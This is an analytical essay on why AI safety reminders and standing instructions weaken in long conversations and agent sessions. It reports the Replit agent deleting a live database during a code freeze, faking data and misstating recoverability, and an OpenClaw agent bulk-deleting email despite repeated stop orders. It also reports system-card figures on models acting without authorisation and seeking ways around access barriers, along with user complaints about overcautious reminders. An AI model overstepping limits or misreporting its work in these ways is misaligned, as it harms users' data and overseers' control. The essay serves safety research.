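By August 2025, OpenAI had seen ChatGPT's safeguards weaken in real conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which followed cases of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, acknowledges that the safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

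OpenAI didn't give a rate or a mechanism. Several mechanisms would fit its statement, including the model imitating its earlier replies and the user gradually reframing the subject. The statement is about behaviour learned in training rather than rules written in the context, and it agrees with what Salmani and Lewis found in long hostile conversations.

### What OpenAI changed

A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would pass some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the switch happens message by message and is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). Menon and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this to help, since reasoning versions were usually better at resisting a bad history.

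OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable in a test built from long conversations, which OpenAI had selected because models were likely to fail in them. It's unclear whether this figure is a share of conversations or of replies. If it is a share of replies, a conversation with many risky moments could still easily contain an unsafe reply.

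The next change dealt with requests that look harmless until they are read beside something the user wrote much earlier, perhaps in another chat. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which a model writes and the software supplies when a serious concern arises. This resembles the restored rules in Shen and colleagues' experiment, except that here the software restores facts about the user. OpenAI reports that, with these summaries and further training, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, because a 50 percent improvement could be a rise from 20 to 30 percent or from 60 to 90 percent.

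Progress has also been uneven. OpenAI tests its models in long simulated conversations where another program plays a difficult user. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in conversations about self-harm, 97.7 percent of GPT-5.4's replies complied with policy, but only 86.8 percent of GPT-5.5's and 85.6 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, did better than Sol. The conversations are deliberately hard, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. They are also averages over all replies, so they don't show whether late replies were worse than early ones.

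An outside audit, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), also found mixed results. ChatGPT-5 reinforced users' delusions less than ChatGPT-4o did, but updated models still behaved badly to a substantial degree. Conversations with nearly the same overall level of a bad behaviour could develop very differently from turn to turn, so an average can hide behaviour that gets worse during a conversation. Results also differed greatly between ChatGPT and OpenAI's API, which most automated tests use.

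ChatGPT also reminds its users to consider taking a break during very long sessions. People read this reminder, so what is known about habituation to notices applies to it, and those who most need a break will have seen it most often.

### Reminders addressed to the model

Anthropic's chat product, Claude, also inserts reminders that only the model is supposed to read. Codependent AI, a user blog, describes the "long conversation reminder" as an instruction that the software adds to the end of the user's message once the conversation passes a certain length or a classifier flags it. Noqta (2026), a small technology site, likewise reports that the reminder repeats instructions about the user's wellbeing after a certain number of tokens. The text that users have posted as the reminder instructs Claude to avoid encouraging self-destructive behaviour, skip praise for the user's question, and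 use emojis only on request.

Reinjection puts the reminder right beside the message the model is about to answer, where it should have the most influence. But when length is the trigger, the reminder appears whether or not the conversation calls for it. For example, a long conversation with a novelist revising a chapter for the fortieth time triggers the same text about self-destructive behaviour as a long conversation with someone in distress.

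Users complained of over-caution and distraction. UX Magazine quotes one whose long conversations all turned into discussions of how annoying the reminders were. Others described a productive collaboration in which Claude abruptly became critical after the reminder appeared in its displayed reasoning. These complaints come from an opinion piece, and people whose long chats went well had no reason to write in. Still, the distraction is plausible, because when Xiang increased attention to an instruction, the model also wrote about the instruction itself much more often. A user who objects to the reminder adds more text about it, which the model may then imitate.

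If the complaints are accurate, these users had the opposite of a habituation problem, because the reminder kept affecting the replies too much.

It's hard to trace how Anthropic has revised the reminder. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its chat apps and marks the changes between versions, but Claude receives those prompts at the start of every conversation and the reminder later. Outsiders know the reminder mainly from copies that users have posted.

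Users also reported in 2026 that Claude kept telling them to go to sleep, sometimes at 8:30 in the morning. This may or may not be related to the behaviour described above. Noqta attributes it to the wellbeing instructions in the system prompt combined with the long conversation reminder, but offers no proof. It also reports that the advice sometimes came after a brief coding session, which a reminder triggered by length wouldn't explain. Fortune (2026) quotes an outside guess that Claude produces closing phrases when its context is nearly full, but that wouldn't explain the advice after brief sessions either. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called the behaviour "a bit of a character tic" and said the company hoped to fix it in future models. Anthropic could test the reminder's role by replaying the same conversations with and without it.

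Coding agents also receive automatically inserted text. Claude Code loads a project's instruction file into the context without displaying it to the user. Anthropic advises keeping this file under 200 lines and moving some material into rules that load only when the agent works on certain files. This keeps the standing text short and loads those rules close to when they apply.

*What Anthropic Did This Time* (Dustin, 2026) describes complaints that an inserted warning about how many tokens remained made Claude stop work too early. As with the chat reminder, the evidence comes from annoyed users, and a task can end early for many other reasons.

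### A deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that nobody was supposed to change the live system. During the freeze, the agent deleted the live database, which according to Fortune (2025) held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

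Lemkin had given the instruction more than once, but it is uncertain exactly how many times. SaaStr reports that the agent kept changing code during the freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) also quotes Lemkin on the eleven warnings, but just after describing a different failure, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. Some of the warnings may therefore have been about the fake data, and some may have come after the deletion.

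The rule against unapproved changes was probably still in the agent's context when it deleted Lemkin's work. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reproduces messages in which the agent cited the line "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" from a file called replit.md. According to Replit's documentation, the agent automatically reads this file into its context when it processes a request. But the documentation may describe a later version of the product, and Replit warns there that the agent may not fully process a very large file. In the thread *Replit.md fundamental issue* on Replit's user forum, several people complain that the agent overlooks the file, and one asks it to read the file at the start of every new chat. The agent may also have reread the file only after Lemkin challenged it, so quoting the rule afterwards doesn't prove that the rule was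 in its context when it ran the command.

The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" at seeing an empty database and had run a command it thought was safe because another tool had reported no changes. This explanation may not be reliable, since a model's account of its own motives is just more generated text, and the agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't recover the data. But the part about the command is at least plausible. SaaStr explains that the test and live versions of the app shared a single database, which Lemkin hadn't realised, so a command that is routine during testing could destroy live data. If the agent did think the command was safe, it may have had the rule in its context and misjudged whether the command broke it.

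Habituation would mean that early warnings worked better than later ones, and nothing in these accounts suggests that this was true of the eleven warnings the agent ignored. Lemkin presumably repeated himself because the agent kept breaking the rule, so the failures partly explain the number of warnings. Imitation is a somewhat better explanation, since by then the history would have contained several warnings followed by violations. Nobody has published the full history or replayed it with the violations removed, so this remains a guess.

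The agent broke the freeze again on 20 July, just after Lemkin had posted that there was no way to enforce one in such apps. He said it happened in the "very" first talk of the day, so a long day's work can't explain the failure, though the agent may still have been reading the history of earlier days.

In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for testing and live use, better ways to restore data, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. With separate databases, the same mistake would have destroyed only test data, whether or not the agent followed its instructions. SaaStr doubted that even the planning mode would enforce a freeze. Lemkin told Fortune that what he had since learned would not have prevented the incident, but that he would have challenged the agent's claims about the damage.

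### A deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected her email to OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her own computer. Willison (2026) reproduces her account. She asked the agent to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It began deleting messages in bulk. She tried to stop it from her phone but eventually had to run to the computer.

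According to Yue, the same routine had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. On this account, she gave the instruction once for this inbox, and it was no longer in the context when the deletions began.

The explanation fits the timing, because the agent failed soon after moving to an inbox large enough to need compaction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the routine had worked for weeks before that. But a larger inbox also means a longer context and more chances to break the rule. Yue wasn't sure this was the full explanation. She had earlier deleted every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive, and wondered whether she had missed one. CoClaw, a third-party site about the agent, notes that the public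 record doesn't independently confirm that compaction caused the loss. Confirming it would require the summary that compaction produced.

The screenshot that Willison describes shows Yue asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing, telling it not to do that at 6:01, and telling it to stop at 6:02 and again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands. Compaction also can't easily explain this, because the orders were only minutes old. The software may have held them back until the agent finished its current run, so that the model never read them in time, which would be a fault in the software's controls. Or the model may have read them and continued anyway, which would be a fault in the model. Rewording the original instruction would not fix either fault.

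Afterwards the agent wrote that it had saved a hard rule to its memory, requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. Saving the rule was sensible because, as one of OpenClaw's maintainers explains on VelvetShark, rules in certain files survive compaction while instructions typed in the conversation do not. OpenClaw's *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable* lets operators choose which sections of an instruction file the software restores after each compaction, and its example includes a section called "Red Lines". The same maintainer says prompts can't enforce anything, and recommends permission checks and limits on the agent's tools.

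Both incidents show that agents break standing instructions in real use, with real losses. We can't estimate from them how often this happens, because people seldom post about an agent that left their data alone. They are also poor evidence of why the agents did it, since each happened once and nobody has rerun either with one condition changed.

### Measured failures in 2026

OpenAI has since published rates of serious misbehaviour by its models on its own staff's coding tasks. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers took 54,218 past tasks, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had two models each redo that turn with simulated tools. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 73 turns by GPT-5.6 Sol (about 1 in 740) and 34 by GPT-6 Astra (about 1 in 1,600). Since each task contributed only one turn, the risk over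 a whole session could be much higher.

The flagged cases don't look much like forgetting. In an example from the GPT-5.6 system card, a user had authorised Sol to delete three named virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find machines with those names, it ran its cleanup on three others without asking. OpenAI attributes such failures mainly to overeagerness to finish the task and a tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

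Models can also fail to follow a warning they have just received. In one set of tests, OpenAI started each run just after the model had hit a barrier, such as a message denying it access. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64 percent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19 percent. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and the tests left out safeguards that would have stopped some attempts. But the warning was among the newest text in the context, so its distance from the model's response can't explain the result.

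More explicit rules helped in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which gave Astra simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. Astra often considered in its reasoning that the setting might be simulated, so the rates in real use could differ.

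OpenAI also measured the effect of stating a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. The tests used realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and other traps. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in an outcome such as an unauthorised purchase or a data leak.

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.7 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.5 | 5.7 |
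| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8 | 8.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4 | 3.0 |

The written policy more than halved the failures of the three older models but made little difference to Astra, which rarely failed even without it. The policy still seemed to lower Astra's failures on purchases and other transactions, from 6.8 to 4.3 percent, but data leaks stayed at about 4.5 percent.

OpenAI has begun to replace some cautionary text with training. It used to give its coding models extra prompts telling them not to overwrite a user's work, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without them. In tests, GPT-5.5 avoided overwriting in 88 percent of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 83 percent. Each model both avoided overwriting and finished the task correctly in 44 percent of cases. The models differ in many other ways, so these results don't isolate the effect of dropping the prompts. Compaction can't delete trained caution,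 but OpenAI's experience with conversations about suicide and self-harm shows that it, too, can weaken as a conversation gets longer.

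## What varying or rotating reminders should do for a language model

A developer who wants to remind an agent of a rule during a long task can word the reminders in at least four ways. Suppose the agent must save a copy of a customer's record before changing it. The software could repeat the same reminder each time, reword it each time ("Never edit a record until you have saved a copy"), or rotate through a fixed set of versions. It could also write each reminder for the action at hand ("You are about to change Ms Park's address, so save a copy of her record first").

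Varied warnings held people's attention longer in the Brigham Young experiments, and tobacco law requires the warnings on cigarette packs to rotate. Whether variation helps a language model depends on why its reminders would become less effective.

### What each cause predicts

If models habituate to the exact wording of a reminder, rewording it each time should work better than repeating it verbatim, and rotating through a fixed set of versions should fall in between. After sixteen reminders in a rotation of four, each version has appeared only four times, so the sixteenth reminder should work at least as well as the fourth would have under verbatim repetition. New wording should help much less if models habituate to the message itself, as Sokolov reported for people.

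If the cause is dilution, the number and recency of the reminders should matter much more than their wording. If the model instead has trouble recognizing that the rule applies to this action, only the reminder about Ms Park should help much.

If a language model imitates its own earlier responses, a reworded reminder might work slightly better than an exact repeat after several ignored reminders, because the situation looks less like the earlier failures. But if the model obeyed the earlier reminders, an exact repeat should work better, because it fits the pattern of obedience. Habituation to wording favours rewording in both cases, so testing the model after obeyed reminders can tell the two explanations apart.

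| Why reminders lose force | Same text | Reworded each time | Rotation of four | Written for the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation to the wording | Weakens with each use | Stays strong | Weakens more slowly | Stays strong |
| Habituation to the message | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens | Weakens, perhaps more slowly |
| Dilution of attention | Works while recent | Works while recent | Works while recent | Works while recent, perhaps better |
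| Relevance is hard to see | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Works |
| Imitation | Strong after obedience, weak after violations | Same pattern, but milder | In between | Same pattern, but milder |

### Does exact repetition wear a reminder out?

The most direct claim that language models habituate to repeated reminders comes from an engineering report, *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026). It describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent that inserts short reminders just before the model is likely to go wrong. Bui writes that a reminder at every step "becomes noise the model learns to ignore", so OpenDev limits most reminders to between one and three uses. But the report gives no rates, and it also describes agents that got stuck responding to the reminder itself. Those agents were giving the reminder too much attention, so the limits may help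 for reasons other than habituation.

Other evidence suggests that repetition helps. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports the benefit in its title, and in Robinette and colleagues' experiments, restating an instruction in every message helped almost as much with 50 copies as with 10.

Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, measured the response to repetition more closely, though with single words instead of rules. Fifteen open models classified nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other words between appearances. In base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, repetition made the right answer more probable at every distance. In most of the instruction-tuned models the benefit was smaller and faded with distance, and in the largest one from the Qwen 2.5 family it became a disadvantage.

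A response that gets worse with repetition resembles habituation, but a habituated response should recover as the gap grows, and here distance has the opposite effect. The models could also read their own earlier answers. When Ren and Wang replaced those answers with dots, base models kept only about 15 percent of the benefit, so most of it depended on the answers rather than the repeated word.

Dilution has better support, at least in small models. Xiang told a model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer only in French and then sent it eight messages in English. After the first turn, the share of replies in French fell from 90 percent to between 81 and 87 percent. Increasing the model's attention to the instruction kept the share between 90 and 96 percent in the last three turns. A constant increase worked about as well as one that grew with the context.

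Recency may matter more for some models than for others. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) varied the position of constraints within a single prompt. Claude, Gemini and Mixtral models followed later constraints better than earlier ones, while Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models did not.

Some failures happen too early in a conversation for dilution or habituation to explain them. *Models Recall What They Violate* scored one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, after each turn of a conversation where the user pressed for changes. Nearly nine-tenths of its total drop in adherence came at the second turn. GPT-5.4's adherence didn't drop.

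Reminders written for the situation seem to work better than generic ones. Bui found that a generic "try again" message after an error helped much less than specific advice, such as telling the agent to reread a file that had changed. In Leins and colleagues' experiment, the tailored instructions slowed persona drift by 87 percent. Neither result shows that new wording made the difference, because the specific messages also contained more useful information.

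### When the history teaches the wrong lesson

The developers of the agent Manus deliberately vary the phrasing, templates and order in the record of the agent's actions and results. Ji (2025), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, reports that an agent reviewing a batch of 20 résumés often repeats similar actions because its context is full of them. The variation is meant to keep the agent from imitating its own history, so this is not a direct reason to vary a reminder that the agent is obeying.

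Showing an agent an earlier task that includes a check can have a large effect. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents on a task after the earlier task in their context had gone out of date. When the researchers wrote an earlier task that included checking the stored result, the agents copied the check in 84 percent of runs and succeeded in 88 percent. When the agents had done the earlier task themselves, they checked in 30 percent and succeeded in 46 percent.

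However, removing a failure doesn't correct it. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) studied six very small models that had just made a failed tool call. With the call and its error message in the context, the probability of choosing the same call again from four options rose from 6 to 54 percent. Most of the increase came from the text of the call itself, and an instruction not to repeat it didn't help. Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong removed about three-quarters of the effect. Deleting the whole attempt made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because it restored the context that had produced the mistake.

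Ji gives nearly the opposite advice, to leave failed actions in the context so that the model avoids them. Manus uses much larger models, and Gumaan found that the copying effect weakened with size, so both may be right about the models they used. When a model ignores a reminder, it seems safer for the software to replace the violation with a compliant action, or to start afresh with the rule stated more prominently.

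A fresh context also has to be free of notes from earlier interactions. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents carried over notes they had saved after a user objected in low-stakes situations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in fewer than 1 percent of everyday scenarios without memory and in 79 percent with the notes. For Claude Fable 5, the rate with notes was only about 5 percent.

It is less certain that ignoring a rule once makes a model keep ignoring it. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) found that when a model's first reply broke a design requirement, about 68 percent of its replies at each of the next three turns did too. But whatever provoked the first violation in those conversations may also have provoked the later ones. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents that had broken a rule often corrected themselves when the user just asked them to double-check, although a GLM model's violations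 tended to persist.

### What variation costs

Two sentences that mean the same thing to a person can have very different effects on a model. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models to answer questions in an exact number of words. The table shows how often nine models complied with four wordings of that requirement.

| Wording | Compliance (%) |
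|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 54.9 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words. | 48.2 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N. | 36.7 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 33.8 |

A developer who rotated through these four would get an average of 43.4 percent, 11.5 points less than from the first alone. Rotation would help only if habituation reduced the effect of the first wording by more than that. The rule is artificial and each model read it once, so the gap for a safety rule could be smaller or larger.

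Developers can't reliably tell which wordings work equally well just by reading them. Five people agreed that another wording, "Your answer should have no length other than N words", required exactly N words, yet it lowered compliance by 12.2 points. The best form also differs from one rule to another. When Zhan and colleagues asked for output in a strict data format, the "avoid" wording did best.

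Stricter wording doesn't reliably improve compliance either. In *IH-Benchmark* (2026), a stricter version of the rules in the system prompt raised average compliance from 78.3 to 93.2 percent, but the strictest version achieved only 85.0 percent. DeepSeek V3.1's compliance fell from 88.6 percent with the stricter version to 41.1 percent with the strictest. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), by contrast, all four paraphrases of a request to try several approaches made models reason more, though the increase ranged from threefold to nearly sevenfold.

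Using more versions of a reminder also gives a model more chances to fail on at least one. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, found that GPT-5 passed 95.9 percent of single prompts in a standard test, but passed all ten related versions of a prompt only about 78 percent of the time. Some of their versions changed the requirement or added another, so rewording alone would probably cause fewer failures.

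Rewording a reminder can accidentally change the rule. "Back up important records before editing them" leaves the agent to decide which records are important. If that version stays in the context beside a stricter one, the agent could follow whichever is easier. It might also treat the versions as separate requirements. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found that none of the five models tested ever satisfied every rule when given 80 at once, though sixteen versions of one rule should be much easier to follow than sixteen different rules.

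The extra computing cost comes mainly from changing old text. Providers can store the processed form of a context and reuse it up to the first token that differs. Ji reports that Claude Sonnet in 2025 cost $0.30 per million stored tokens and $3 per million new ones. If the software edits a reminder near the start of a 100,000-token context, reading the context at the next step costs about 30 cents instead of 3. Adding a new version at the end avoids this cost, and removing the latest reminder after one reply costs little.

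Reminders are harder to audit when their text keeps changing. OpenDev keeps its reminders in plain-text files, so a reviewer can read every one before the agent runs. A reviewer can also read a rotation of four versions in advance, though each version needs testing on each model. If another model writes the reminder during the task, the text can only be checked afterwards or by more software, and it may leave out a condition or include an invented one.

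### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could test for habituation by giving an agent a long series of customer requests, divided into 16 blocks. Each block would open with a 40-token notice, continue with about 1,000 tokens of routine work, and end with a request to change a record. A program would check whether the agent saved a copy of the record before changing it.

The rule should be one that training doesn't already cover, and hard enough that models follow it perhaps 70 percent of the time after a single reminder. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) found no effect of reminders or distance in a controlled comparison, but four of the six models were already close to perfect, which left little room for an effect to show.

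The experiment would cross three choices, giving eight conditions. The reminder would either keep the same wording or use a different one of 16 versions each time. After the test, it would either stay in the context or be replaced by a neutral notice of equal length. It would appear either in every block or only in every fourth, with neutral notices in the others. The neutral notices would keep all the contexts equally long at any given block. At blocks 4, 8, 12 and 16, the latest reminder would also be equally far from the test in every condition. Two further conditions could test rotation and reminders written for the next action.

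Some versions may be more forceful than others, which could distort the result, so each conversation with a fixed wording should use one of the 16 versions, chosen at random. Every version would then be equally common in both wording conditions at each block, and the conditions would differ systematically only in whether the earlier reminders matched the latest one.

To control for imitation, the researchers could edit the history much as Robinette and colleagues did, changing only the relevant step in the model's own work so that the model always complies in one set of histories and always violates the rule in another. They should leave a third set of the agent's histories unedited, because *Experience Rot* found that hand-written histories with a checking step showed only about a fifth of the harm caused by agents' own experience. They would run each test on a copy of the conversation and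 discard the answer.

About 390 conversations per condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference when adherence is near 50 percent. Testing whether varied wording shrinks a decline by 10 points would take about twice as many.

The main comparison is between keeping all 16 reminders and keeping only the latest. These invented figures show possible adherence at block 16, in percent, after a compliant history:

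| Explanation | Only the latest kept | All kept, same wording | All kept, varied wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habituation to the wording | 70 | 50 | 68 |
| Habituation to the message | 70 | 50 | 52 |
| Dilution without habituation | 70 | 85 | 85 |

Habituation requires earlier reminders kept in the context to make the latest one less effective than it would be alone. Smaller gains from each new reminder are not enough to show this. If adherence rose from 70 to 80 and then to 85 percent, the second gain would be smaller only because the earlier reminders were still working.

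The two necessary marks in Smart and colleagues' definition give a precise criterion for habituation. Let *y*[*k*] be adherence after the *k*th reminder when all reminders are kept, divided by adherence at the same block when only the latest is kept. This ratio starts at 1 because the two conditions are identical until the first deletion. If the model habituates, the ratio should fall and then level off, reaching 50/70, or 0.71, in the first row of the table. The researchers would then run eight blocks without reminders and give the reminder again. If the ratio rises above its value at block 16, the response has recovered. The fall should also be smaller when reminders come only every fourth block.

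Both the fall and the recovery have to appear in the compliant histories. If they appear only after violations, imitation is the better explanation. At block 17, the researchers could also try a wording the model hasn't seen and a reminder about a different rule, each on a separate copy of the conversation. If the new wording restores the response, the model had habituated to the old wording. If even the reminder about a different rule has less effect than it does without the earlier reminders, the problem is broader, and overload becomes more likely.

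A final test would put the original reminder in a fresh context. A strong response would be poor evidence of habituation, but a weak one would suggest that saved notes or files had carried something over from earlier contexts. If the ratio never falls below 1 in the main experiment, earlier reminders aren't weakening later ones, and a developer can use the best-tested wording every time.
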